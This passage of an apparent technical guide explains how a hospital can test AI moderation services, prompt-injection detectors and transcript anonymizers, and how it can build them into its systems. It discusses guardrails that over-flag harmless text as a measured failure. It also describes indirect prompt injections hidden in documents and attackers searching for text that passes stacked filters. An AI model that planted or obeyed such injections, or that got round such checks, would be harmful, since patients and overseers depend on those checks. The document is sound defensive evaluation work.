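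The last two rows are the closest to the hospital's task, but their results for the same service differ widely. The 42% comes from simulated crises that included neglect, psychosis and substance misuse, which OpenAI's categories don't cover, so it isn't an estimate of how many self-harm disclosures the service would catch. The 88% comes from the NVIDIA messages, which were about suicide and self-harm, but the hospital can't rely on that figure either, because its patients write differently and it would set its own threshold on the scores.

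Many of the low figures in the other rows probably have the same cause. A service with no category for insider trading will miss requests about it at any sensible threshold. The fixed thresholds also affect the figures. Swaminathan and colleagues set their crisis detector's threshold at 0.01, and at 0.5 it would presumably have caught far fewer patients.

None of these groups belongs to OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, but Choi's, Tan's and Nelson's groups all tested models that they or their employers had built. Each of those models did very well on its own group's data. Some of Kang's co-authors work at Virtue AI, which sells guardrails.

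Krishnan and colleagues asked whether moderation scores can rank people by risk. OpenAI's service had an F1 score of 86 for separating the two more severe levels from the two milder ones, but labelling every post as severe would have scored 79, because 65% of the posts were in the more severe group. On all four levels, the service averaged only 40 and put too many posts in the most severe level. These results support the hospital's decision to exclude ranking by urgency from the service's permitted uses.

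### High scores that mean little

A guardrail can get a high safety score by flagging nearly everything. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general-purpose language models and specialised guardrails, but no commercial moderation services, on nearly 184,000 items of text, images, audio and video. One small model scored 80 out of 100 for safety, but it flagged 62% of the harmless questions in one set and every text that the researchers had replaced with meaningless filler. The hospital can easily run a similar check by including some blank or meaningless messages in its tests.

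A supplier's choice of test data can have a similar effect. Verily's filter caught 99.0% of crises in the company's simulated messages and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others. On the NVIDIA messages, it still caught 98.2%, but the false positive rate rose to 14.1%. At the hospital, false alarms would rise from about 800 a month to 14,000. Nelson and colleagues reported both results, but a supplier could easily have published only the first. The software company ServiceNow tested its guardrail partly on a private dataset it built itself (*AprielGuard*, 2025), so a buyer can't check how closely that test resembles the data the company trained on.

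Public test sets have a different problem, which is that a model may have been trained on them. Nelson and colleagues point out that NVIDIA had trained its guardrail on messages from the NVIDIA dataset. That guardrail caught 91% of the crises in that dataset and 76% of those in the simulated messages, though the two sets differ in other ways too. Combining public datasets doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) used two collections that others had assembled from many public sources, and states that some overlap with its training data is expected.

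Testing with the hospital's own messages avoids this problem, at least the first time. Once the hospital has sent them to a hosted service, the supplier has a copy. The hospital should get written assurance that the supplier won't keep the messages or train on them, and it should use new ones for the next test.

Labels from a language model can also hide misses, especially if the model is related to the one under test. Suppose the service misses 20 of the hospital's 200 disclosures. A model from the same family labels the test data and, because it has similar weaknesses, marks 15 of those 20 as harmless. That leaves 185 messages labelled as disclosures, of which the service catches 180. Its measured recall is therefore 97%, although its true recall is 90%.

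Choi and colleagues chose labelling models from different developers to reduce this risk. Tan and colleagues compared six models with six human raters and kept the three that agreed most with the raters. The hospital could use a model to suggest messages for the clinicians to read, but the clinicians should decide the labels.

### Testing an injection detector

Attackers can adapt their wording, so an injection detector's recall on a fixed test set doesn't set a lower limit on its recall in use. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) states the same caveat about its own tests. The hospital can use such a set to reject a weak detector, but it shouldn't use the measured recall in its risk calculation, although it does so for the moderation service.

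Even this limited test can rule out a lot. Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's downloadable detector, caught 37% of injections in Shire and Kim's test at its default setting. It also caught 37% in Fomin's separate test of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as documents and emails. A downloadable detector from the security company ProtectAI caught 86% in Shire and Kim's test but only 8% in Fomin's. Most of Shire and Kim's items are instructions typed straight to the model, which probably explains much of the difference. The hospital wants to screen uploaded letters, so the lower figure is more relevant.

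Detectors also do worse on material from unfamiliar sources. Fomin combined 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, then trained classifiers on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. He measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. His main classifier achieved 0.996 on test items from the same datasets as its training items, and 0.912 on items from a new dataset. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. *False Sense of Security* (2025) similarly warns about near-perfect results on familiar data.

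Fomin's explanation is that the classifiers partly learned to recognise the datasets. He trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 97% of the time. Some datasets contained only attacks and others only harmless text, so recognising the source was often enough to classify a prompt correctly.

The hospital could make the same mistake by mixing attacks from the internet with letters from its own clinics, because a detector might separate the two by style alone. A better test would use copies of real letters, with test instructions planted in some and the others left unchanged, so that both groups have the same style.

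False alarms don't depend on an attacker, so the hospital can measure them properly. They matter because harmless letters often contain instructions. A clinic might write, "Please disregard our previous letter and stop the tablets." If the detector blocks that letter, the assistant can't tell the patient what it says.

The best of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 score of 99 on ordinary test items and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. But it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts that mentioned security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models. No threshold brought that rate below 10% for any of the three detectors while keeping F1 at 95 or more. Most of the wrongly flagged prompts scored close to 1, so a slightly higher threshold wouldn't have cleared them.

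Shire and Kim emphasise that these are stress-test rates. Ordinary mail would produce far fewer false alarms. Their results by subject are more useful to the hospital. Two of the trained detectors flagged almost none of 250 harmless medical texts but about a quarter of 250 legal ones, so a hospital that receives solicitors' letters and consent forms should test those separately from clinical letters.

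Individual words can cause many false refusals. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), adding to harmless text one word common in attacks raised refusals by 40–50%, while adding a neutral word did not. The hospital can run the same comparison on pairs of letters that differ by one word.

Some newer guardrails handle this better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing such words. IBM's Granite flagged 2% of the prompts with one suspicious word and 11% of those with three. Google's ShieldGemma flagged none, but a detector that hardly ever flags anything will always do well on a test of false alarms, and both versions of ShieldGemma that Kang and colleagues tested missed most of the harmful items in nearly every field.

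The hospital should run this test on whole documents. A long letter might have to be split into ten pieces to fit Prompt Guard 2's length limit, and one flagged piece is enough to block the whole letter. In Fomin's tests, the detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless inputs. If that rate applied to each piece and the errors were independent, the detector would block about 4% of harmless ten-piece letters.

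## Qualifying an anonymization service

A leak from the anonymizer is harder to correct than a disclosure missed by the moderation service, which a nurse may still find in the ordinary queue. Once the outside firm has a transcript with Ruth Keller's name in it, the hospital can ask for it back, but it can't make anyone forget what they read or be sure that no other copy exists.

Removing every name may not be enough either. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley et al., 2026) cites Washington State hospital discharge records that gave the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no names or addresses. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records. The hospital therefore has to look for both direct identifiers, such as a name or phone number, and indirect ones, such as a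 rare diagnosis or an employer, which identify someone only in combination.

Assume that the month's 100,000 messages make up 10,000 transcripts, each with 20 identifiers of either kind.

### How the services find and hide identifiers

Pattern rules match text with a fixed format, such as an email address or a card number with a valid check digit, so they can't recognise names. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, ran a set of these rules on British documents. The rules found 91% of the health service, national insurance and bank numbers but none of the names, addresses or organisations.

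Named-entity models use the surrounding words to label each word as part of a name, an address, a date or ordinary text. Privacy Filter works this way and depends heavily on context. In OpenAI's own tests, it found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the digits, 57% when the phrase came after, and 32% when there was no phrase. Patients asked for a number often reply with bare digits, so the hospital should run the filter on whole transcripts rather than single messages.

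Developers can also instruct a general language model to list the identifiers in a text, then use ordinary software to remove the listed items. Some let the model rewrite the text itself, which is riskier. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025), one small model used this way added invented medical history and treatment advice.

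Combining detection methods catches more identifiers but also removes more harmless text. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) reports that, during development of a toolkit for clinical notes, a language model alone caught 95.6% of identifiers and a clinical named-entity model alone caught 87.0%. Together they caught 98.7%, but precision fell to 57%, from 88% for the language model alone. Asking the language model to check its own findings made the results worse because it discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers.

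Unlike a general product, the hospital already has each patient's name, date of birth, phone number and address on file, so it can search every transcript for those exact values before or after the anonymizer runs. This search won't catch nicknames, misspellings or a sister's name, but it is easy to run and test.

The software can handle an identifier it finds in several ways. **Masking** replaces it with a placeholder such as [NAME]. **Replacement** substitutes a realistic fake, so a reader can't easily tell a missed real name from the invented ones around it. How much this helps depends on how the software chooses the fakes. In *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, two of three strategies still leaked in nearly all of one hospital's documents when the detector missed 5% of identifiers, while the third did substantially better. **Generalization** makes a detail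 less precise, such as by changing "12 March 1961" to "1961". It is useful for indirect identifiers because it can keep the part of a detail that the analysis needs.

### Counting by transcript

Suppliers usually report recall per identifier, but the hospital sends out whole transcripts, and one missed name is enough to expose a patient. If a tool catches each identifier independently with probability r, a transcript with n identifiers comes out clean with probability rⁿ. With 20 identifiers:

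| Recall per identifier | Clean transcripts | Transcripts with a leak, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 6,400 |
| 99% | 82% | 1,800 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 200 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 20 |

*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) puts the usual practical benchmark for clinical text at about 95% recall. At that level, nearly two-thirds of the hospital's transcripts would leak some identifying information.

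The formula assumes that misses are independent, but the share of transcripts that leak depends on how the misses are spread. At 99% recall, the tool misses 2,000 of the month's 200,000 identifiers. If it missed all 20 identifiers in each affected transcript, only 100 transcripts would leak. If it never missed more than one per transcript, 2,000 would. The formula's estimate of 1,800 is therefore close to the worst case.

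Misses tend to cluster within a transcript, because a tool that fails on an unusual surname may fail each time it appears. This exposes fewer patients, but those patients get almost no protection, and they may also be the same kinds of people each month. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) put names, addresses and other identifiers from different cultures into English clinical notes. Microsoft's Presidio found 94% of the Mandarin identifiers it was designed to mask but only 85% of the Bengali ones. They didn't test Polish identifiers, so the hospital would have to.

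A fault that affects one item in every transcript has the opposite effect. If each transcript ends with a ward extension that the tool misses, recall could still be 95%, yet no transcript would be clean. Kuo and colleagues found this kind of miss in one tool, which caught only 24% of phone numbers before fine-tuning because it didn't recognise the hospital's formats for internal extensions and pagers.

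Developers rarely report both the share of identifiers a tool removes and the share of documents that still contain one. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026) report both in *Morpheus* for their own tool, which they ran on 500 synthetic Greek discharge notes. It removed 96.6% of identifiers, but 42% of the notes still contained part or all of at least one. The notes had about 16 identifiers each, so independent misses would have produced almost exactly that 42%.

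Most of what remained was the hospital's name or address. About 10% of the notes kept something linked to the patient, often just a month and year or a street name, and 0.6% kept a complete value, such as a relative's phone number. No patient's own full name or phone number remained. 42%, 10% and 0.6% are therefore all correct leak rates for the same output, and the hospital has to decide which one its limit applies to.

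An average can also hide failures on the identifiers that matter most. In the records Kuo and colleagues used, only 31 of 6,901 names belonged to patients, and the rest were staff names. A tool that missed every patient's name could still have achieved 99.5% recall for names. In Palacios and colleagues' notes, 72% of the identifiers were dates.

The buyer should also check how a test scored partly removed identifiers. Burkin counted an identifier as found if the tool removed any part of it. By that measure, an older tool called Philter found 99.4% of the identifiers in a set of discharge summaries, but it removed only 83% of their characters. Rorris and colleagues counted an identifier as removed only if the tool removed all of it, which is the safer rule for transcripts shared outside the organization.

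### What over-removal costs

One small language model in Kuo and colleagues' test caught 99% of identifying words, but about 12 of every 13 words it removed were harmless, including diagnoses and symptoms. The remaining text would be useless to the firm analysing the hospital's complaints.

Rorris and colleagues marked 6,747 clinical details that their tool should have left unchanged, and it altered 2.8% of them. Three-quarters of the altered details were drug names or conditions named after a person, which look like surnames. Because the tool uses realistic replacements, a drug name can be replaced by the name of a fictional person or street, with nothing to show that the text has changed. A placeholder would at least show the analyst that something was missing.

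In Zambare and colleagues' comparison, Presidio preserved the least clinical information, scoring 0.89 while every other tool scored 0.98 or 0.99. A language model assigned the scores, so the gap is more informative than the exact values.

### What evaluations of available tools found

Kuo and colleagues' test is probably the most useful for a hospital choosing a cloud service. They used 3,650 real radiology and pathology records from a British hospital group, which clinicians had labelled. Microsoft's Azure de-identification service did best overall, with 95% recall and 93% precision. They don't report the share of records in which the service missed an identifier. The records have about five identifying words each, so if misses were independent, roughly one record in five would still contain at least one. The hospital's transcripts have four times as many identifiers.

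Burkin used nursing notes and discharge summaries from an American hospital, with realistic fakes in place of the original identifiers. Beskorovainyi generated 1,000 British documents, including contracts, letters and discharge summaries, with about 26 identifiers each. Both had built competing tools, and Rorris and colleagues tested their own, so the comparisons may favour their tools. The comparisons are still informative about how the other products behave outside their suppliers' benchmarks.

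| Tool | Test | Recall | Documents with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure de-identification service | Kuo and colleagues, hospital records | 95% | Not reported |
| Presidio | Zambare and colleagues, discharge summaries | 91% | Not reported |
| Presidio | Beskorovainyi, British documents | 92.5% of numbers, 58.5% of names, addresses and organisations | 61% |
| Privacy Filter | Beskorovainyi, British documents | 95.7% of numbers, 84.4% of names, addresses and organisations | 81% |
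| GLiNER Guard, downloadable weights | Beskorovainyi, British documents | 95.4% of numbers, 88.9% of names, addresses and organisations | 58% |
| Privacy Filter | Burkin, nursing notes | 33% | Not reported |
| Privacy Filter | Burkin, discharge summaries | 29% | Not reported |
| Stanford/Penn clinical model, downloadable weights | Burkin, nursing notes | 96% | Not reported |
| Stanford/Penn clinical model, downloadable weights | Burkin, discharge summaries | 74% | Not reported |

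Beskorovainyi's leak rates don't count partly masked addresses or organisations as leaks. Counting these would raise the share of leaking documents to 84% for GLiNER Guard, 97% for Privacy Filter and 100% for Presidio. Presidio also leaked in 41% of the clean documents but 89% of those with typing errors, double spaces or unusual number formats. Patients' messages are more like the second group.

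Zambare and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Heider and colleagues, which found that Amazon's medical service had 80% recall. That comparison is too old to be strong evidence of how the current product performs.

Privacy Filter's results vary most. OpenAI reports 98% recall on a public benchmark of synthetic text. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found 82% on synthetic medical consultations, and Burkin found about 30% on clinical notes. The scoring rules differ, but the definitions of what the filter should find probably matter more. OpenAI trained it to find the names of private persons and dates that identify someone. Burkin also counted admission dates and the names of clinicians and hospitals, which are common in clinical notes. Privacy Filter also has no category for organisations, and leaving them out of Beskorovainyi's count lowers its leak rate from 81% to 33%. That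 is still far too high for the hospital, but the drop shows that many of the misses were information the filter wasn't trained to find.

Training on local examples can close some of this gap. OpenAI raised the filter's recall on synthetic legal and medical questions from about 80% to 96% by training it on a tenth of the available examples. But an improvement in one category can hide a decline in another. When Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned the tool that had missed internal phone numbers, its recall for phone numbers rose from 24% to 99%, while its recall for names fell from 98% to 79%.

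The suppliers don't promise more than these results support. OpenAI recommends extra caution and keeping human review in medical settings. Optum's *De-identification service in Azure Health Data Services*, a marketplace listing for the Microsoft product, states that the service doesn't guarantee compliance with US health privacy rules and encourages users to get legal review.

### The legal tests

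The evidence the hospital needs depends on where it operates. The US HIPAA Privacy Rule offers two methods of de-identification, which Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* summarises.

**Safe Harbor** requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier: names; places smaller than a state; dates more precise than a year (and ages over 89); phone, fax, social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers; email, web and IP addresses; vehicle and device identifiers; fingerprints and similar biometrics; full-face photographs; and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The list covers the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

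It isn't always clear which details the list covers. Rorris and colleagues state that Safe Harbor doesn't require removing a hospital's name, while Palacios and colleagues treat local names and abbreviations as identifiers under the last item. This hospital's own name hardly matters because the firm knows who sent the transcripts, but the name of a small specialist clinic that referred the patient matters much more.

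**Expert Determination** requires a qualified expert to find, using statistical or scientific principles, that the risk of identification is very small. JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance* notes that the expert must document the methods and results, and that some risk remains under either de-identification method, even when properly applied.

A tool with a known miss rate fits Expert Determination better than Safe Harbor. Under Safe Harbor, a transcript with a phone number left in it fails, however well the tool did on the others. Under Expert Determination, an expert can weigh the measured miss rate together with what the firm could find out and what its contract forbids.

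Expert Determination is effectively a qualification procedure. A named expert examines particular data for a particular recipient, records the evidence and takes responsibility for the conclusion. The conclusion can include conditions, such as using only one version of the anonymizer or excluding data from certain wards. The rule sets no figure for a "very small" risk of re-identification, so the expert has to choose one and defend it.

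EU law distinguishes anonymous data, which data protection law doesn't cover, from pseudonymous data, which someone can link back to a person using additional information kept elsewhere. In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on that distinction in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. As datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains, the Board replaced names with random codes that only it could link back to people, then passed comments to a third party.

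In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU Court of Justice decided that pseudonymous data isn't always personal data for the recipient. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* says the test is whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. But the court also held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR, which covers hospitals and companies, uses the same definitions.

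The cleaned transcripts therefore remain personal data for an EU hospital, because it still has the originals. They might be anonymous for the firm, but only if the firm has no reasonable means of identifying the patients. Even then, the hospital must tell patients about the firm when it collects their messages. A transcript with a full name left in it is personal data for the firm too, so the leak rate affects whether the firm is receiving personal data. An expert's report like the American one would be a sensible way to document that assessment, although EU law doesn't prescribe it.

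### Sending raw text to the anonymizer

A hosted anonymizer must receive the original text to clean it. If the hospital uses one to protect its 10,000 transcripts from another firm, it discloses all of them to the anonymizer's supplier, names included. The only identifying details the other firm would see are those the tool missed. The disclosure to the supplier needs its own legal basis and contract. The contract is a business associate agreement in the US and normally a data processing agreement in the EU.

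Palacios and colleagues sent real notes on children with cancer to language models hosted by Amazon, under a business associate agreement that barred the supplier from keeping prompts and outputs or using them for training. Microsoft says its Azure service is stateless and keeps customers' data within their own part of the cloud. The hospital should have terms like these in its contract, because a product page can change.

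The same rules apply to testing. A trial with real transcripts is already a disclosure, so the hospital has to sign the agreement before it uploads any transcripts.

The hospital can avoid this disclosure by running a code library or downloaded model on its own computers. Burkin's toolkit, including its language model, ran on a single workstation with a 16 GB graphics card. It took 0.4 seconds to process a nursing note and 7.5 seconds to process a discharge summary. Even at the slower speed, the hospital could process a month's transcripts in about 21 hours. A hosted service would therefore have to be clearly better on the hospital's own text to justify the extra disclosure.

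### An acceptance test for the hospital's transcripts

The hospital's privacy officer first sets a limit on how many anonymized transcripts may still contain all or part of a direct identifier of a patient or relative. Suppose the limit is 20 a month, or 0.2%. By the rule of three, the hospital needs about 1,500 transcripts without a leak to show that the service meets it. If two people each read every transcript, at three minutes per transcript, the reading takes 150 hours in total. Unlike disclosures, identifiers appear in every transcript, so the readers don't have to search thousands of irrelevant ones.

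| Check | Sample | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers of patients and relatives | 1,500 random transcripts, one per patient | None left, even in part |
| Names and addresses likely to cause trouble, such as Polish ones | 300 further transcripts for each group | None left, even in part |
| Symptoms, drugs and complaints that the analysis needs | 1,000 marked details | No more than 3% altered |
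| Identification from what remains | The 100 cleaned transcripts with the most unusual details | No patient identified |

The readers label the original transcripts blind, as in the moderation test. They also need a written list of local identifiers, including ward nicknames, building names and the formats of internal phone numbers. Even trained annotators overlook some of these. In Palacios and colleagues' study, language models removed 414 items that the reference labels didn't include. An expert checked 49 of them, and all were real identifiers. A third reader should therefore review everything the tool removed that the other readers didn't mark.

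The last check is a motivated intruder test. Someone with no access to hospital records tries to identify patients from the cleaned transcripts, using search engines, social media and local news. The hospital should choose the transcripts most likely to identify a patient, such as those that mention a rare disease, a local accident or an unusual job. If the intruder succeeds, the hospital has to generalize or remove that kind of detail and repeat the check with other transcripts. If the intruder identifies no one, the result is weaker evidence, because another intruder might know the patient.

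The hospital runs the test on the whole chain, including its own search for known names and numbers, with the settings it will use later. It should record what it counted as identifying, how it drew the sample, who reviewed the labels, and the confidence limits on the result. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting these details for any release of clinical text. In the US, the expert can use this record for the determination.

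To have a three-in-four chance of leaving no leaks in the 1,500 transcripts, a tool would need a true leak rate of about 0.02%, or one transcript in 5,000. Given the published results, the hospital should expect an automatic tool to fail if used alone. Searching for known values as well may catch much of what the tool misses. If that isn't enough, the hospital can send fewer transcripts. Staff could read 500 cleaned transcripts in about 25 hours and correct what the tool missed, and 500 may be plenty for analyzing common complaints.

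## Building the component in so that its failures can be tolerated

A moderation service with a true recall of 98% will still miss about four of the hospital's disclosures a month. That figure assumes that every message reaches the service and that the assistant reads every result correctly. The hospital has to decide in advance how it will notice each kind of failure and what the assistant will do next.

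| Failure | How the hospital can notice | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Missed disclosure | Nurses mark disclosures they find in the ordinary queue; staff read a random sample of unflagged messages | Contact the patient, look up the score, keep the message for the next test |
| False alarm | The nurse marks the flag as false | Handle as an ordinary request; review the threshold if there are more than 1,000 a month |
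| Timeout | No result after 10 seconds | Send the message to the urgent queue |
| Outage | Several errors in a row, or a test message that never arrives | Send every message to the urgent queue until the service recovers |
| Quota limit | A "too many requests" error; an earlier warning at 70% of the quota | As for an outage, with a pause before each retry |
| Truncated input | A length check before sending; a long test message with the disclosure in its last line | Split the text into overlapping pieces and flag the message if any piece scores above the threshold |
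| Misread response | The score is missing, isn't a number or lies outside 0 to 1 | Send the message to the urgent queue; never fill in a zero |
| Wrong configuration | A comparison with the approved settings at start-up | Turn off automatic replies and send messages to staff |

The acceptance test has measured misses and false alarms, which are ordinary classifier errors. The other failures are conventional software faults, and the hospital's programmers can detect nearly all of them if they look.

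### Checking the result before acting on it

OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores in the same call that generates a reply. This inline moderation is convenient, but it doesn't block anything. OpenAI states that the model still generates normally, so the application has to check the scores before it shows the text or acts on it. For a patient's message, the assistant could work like this:

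1. Save the message where staff can find it, before calling any outside service.
2. Request a reply and moderation scores, with streaming turned off.
3. Look for an error in the moderation results. If there is one, send the message to the urgent queue.
4. Compare the message's self-harm/intent score with the hospital's threshold of 0.10. If it is higher, send the message to the urgent queue and show the patient a text that clinicians have written, with a crisis number.
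5. Check the scores for the model's reply. Only then show the reply or carry out any action it requests.

Streaming has to be off because the scores arrive after the model has finished. An assistant that displayed the reply word by word would show all of it before the check.

A programmer might also read OpenAI's yes-or-no flag instead of the score, which would bypass the hospital's threshold. If the flag corresponded to a threshold of 0.50, the candidate service from the acceptance test would catch 93% of disclosures instead of 99.5%, and misses would rise from one a month to 14. In categories that support only text, OpenAI returns a score of 0 for an image without checking it, so the zero isn't evidence that the image is harmless.

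For the hospital, a separate call to the moderation endpoint is probably better. In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply to a developer recommends the standalone endpoint for screening input before the model processes it. A separate call also means that a failed or slow generation needn't delay the flag. The developer also reports that the scores were in a different part of the response than the documentation said. Code written from the documentation alone would have found no scores, and the consequences would depend on how it treated a missing value.

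Microsoft's bundled filter has a more dangerous default. According to *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The response carries the usual success code, 200, and the only sign of the failure is an error message in an object called content_filter_results. An earlier version of the page, *Content filtering*, calls the object content_filter_result, without the final "s". A developer's post, *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, shows a response that contained both objects, with the error in the singular one and nothing in the plural one. A program that checked only the plural one would have missed the error.

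When the same filter blocks a prompt, the application gets error code 400, which usually means a malformed request. An assistant that treats it that way would tell a suicidal patient that something went wrong and ask her to try again. The hospital's code has to recognise that the filter blocked her message and send it to a nurse.

### When the service is down

A service with 99.9% availability is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If messages arrive evenly, about 100 of the hospital's 100,000 arrive during that time. They contain 0.2 disclosures on average, or one every five months.

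| Choice | What happens to the 100 messages | Effect on disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Pass them unscreened | The assistant answers as usual | One goes unnoticed about every five months |
| Withhold them | The patient sees an error and has to write again | One goes unread about as often, and that patient gets no answer either |
| Send them to staff | A nurse reads all of them | None goes unnoticed if the nurse keeps up |

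Engineers call passing traffic during a fault "failing open" and blocking it "failing closed". Failing closed is the worst choice here, because the danger is that nobody reads the message. Sending the messages to staff instead adds only about 8% to the urgent queue.

The extra messages arrive together. In a 43-minute outage, the nurse would get one every 26 seconds instead of the usual one or two an hour. The hospital can show her the messages that contain a phrase from its keyword table before the others. When the service recovers, it can screen the unopened messages and return the unflagged ones to the ordinary queue.

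This won't work for a long outage. A nine-hour outage would breach the availability requirement, but the hospital still has to plan for one. About 1,250 messages would arrive, including two or three disclosures, and a nurse who spent 30 seconds on each message would need more than ten hours. The hospital should set a limit, perhaps an hour, after which it calls in more staff or closes the message box and shows telephone numbers instead.

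The other two components should fail closed. If the injection detector is down, the assistant can tell the patient that it can't read the uploaded letter yet. If the anonymizer is down, the outside firm can wait a day for its transcripts.

The default settings may not match any of these choices. API7, which makes software that routes traffic between applications and AI models, says that its failure settings normally determine what happens when a guardrail check can't finish, but that some streaming and decoding paths have stricter or fixed handling. The hospital has to check how the path it uses handles these failures.

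### Why a second filter helps less than it seems to

The hospital might add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each misses 5% of disclosures. If their misses are independent, both filters miss 0.25% of disclosures (5% × 5%), or one every two months.

Now suppose that 30% of each filter's misses have a shared cause, such as indirect wording that neither model recognises. Both filters miss 1.5% of disclosures for that reason. Each misses another 3.5% for unrelated reasons, and these misses coincide by chance in 3.5% × 3.5% = 0.12% of disclosures. In total, both filters miss about 1.6% of disclosures, or three a month, which is more than six times the figure for independent filters.

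*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, uses the same kind of sum for protective barriers. It points out that even a fairly small shared cause can make up most of the total when independent failures are rare. In the example, the shared cause accounts for 1.5 of the 1.6 percentage points.

York's white paper on guardrails warns against the extreme case of guarding a model with the same model. If the hospital asked the assistant's own language model to double-check each message, the model would probably miss the same phrases it missed when writing the reply.

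Researchers often measure how far errors coincide as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors. For two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both miss rates at 5%, the joint miss rate is 0.25% + 4.75% × ρ. The hospital can accept at most 2%, so ρ has to be 0.37 or lower.

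#### How far errors coincide in practice

The most relevant measurement is in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested checks on actions that AI agents propose, such as shell commands. The checks should have blocked 560 of the 1,119 labelled actions. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these 560. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but the actual overlap was 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. With that correlation, the hospital's two filters, which each miss 5% of disclosures, would let about 2.3% past both. That is 4.6 disclosures a month, just over the limit of 4.

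Buying the second filter from another company may not help much. Yang expresses each combination as the number of independent layers that would miss as many actions. A judge from OpenAI paired with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek was equivalent to only about 1.3 independent layers, no better than two judges from one company.

Studies of other tasks point the same way:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often.
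- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent models would have been wrong together on fewer than one. The panel was worth about two independent votes.
- *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

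A different model family can reduce shared errors, but the hospital shouldn't count on it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate them.

None of these studies used patients' messages, and most tested general language models rather than moderation classifiers. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared guardrail models and found only modest agreement between Meta's Llama Guard and two others (kappas of 0.30 and 0.34). That doesn't show that their errors are independent, because the models learned different definitions of harm and can disagree about a text without either being wrong by its own definition.

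A different kind of check may add more. Yang's set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the actions, and together with one of the judges it missed 1.3%, about what we would expect if their misses were independent. But the rules' developers had tuned them on one of the three test collections and patched them after seeing another. On the third, the rules missed 53%. Dangerous commands also have more recognisable patterns than expressions of despair, so the result doesn't show how many of the service's misses the hospital's keyword table would catch.

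#### Testing the pair

A second filter's recall, measured alone, is a poor guide to how much it adds to the filters already in place. Yang found that an extra set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

The hospital could run the second filter on disclosures that the first one missed, but there would be very few of these, because a first filter that passes the acceptance test misses at most two of 313 disclosures. It is easier to test the two filters as one component and count a miss only when both fail. If at least one of them catches each of 149 randomly drawn disclosures, their combined recall is at least 98% with 95% confidence, however correlated their misses are.

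The test must cover false alarms too. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and either one can raise a flag, the nurses get between about 1,000 and 2,000 false alarms a month. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a stack of seven safeguards refused more harmless prompts than expected from measuring each one separately. The hospital should compare the pair with the first filter alone, its threshold lowered until it raises as many false alarms as the pair. If the first filter then catches as many disclosures as the pair, the second isn't worth buying.

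The hospital shouldn't use a joint miss rate for the injection detector, because an attacker can look for text that passes both filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled stack, and in every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the attack succeeded more often than separate measurements of the layers had implied.

Two filters can also fail together for reasons unrelated to their models. If the hospital's own code cuts every message to 1,000 characters before passing it on, neither filter receives a disclosure that comes after that point. A network fault or an expired payment card can disable both at once. Each filter should get the original text and, if possible, use a separate connection and account.

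### Isolation, start-up checks and logs

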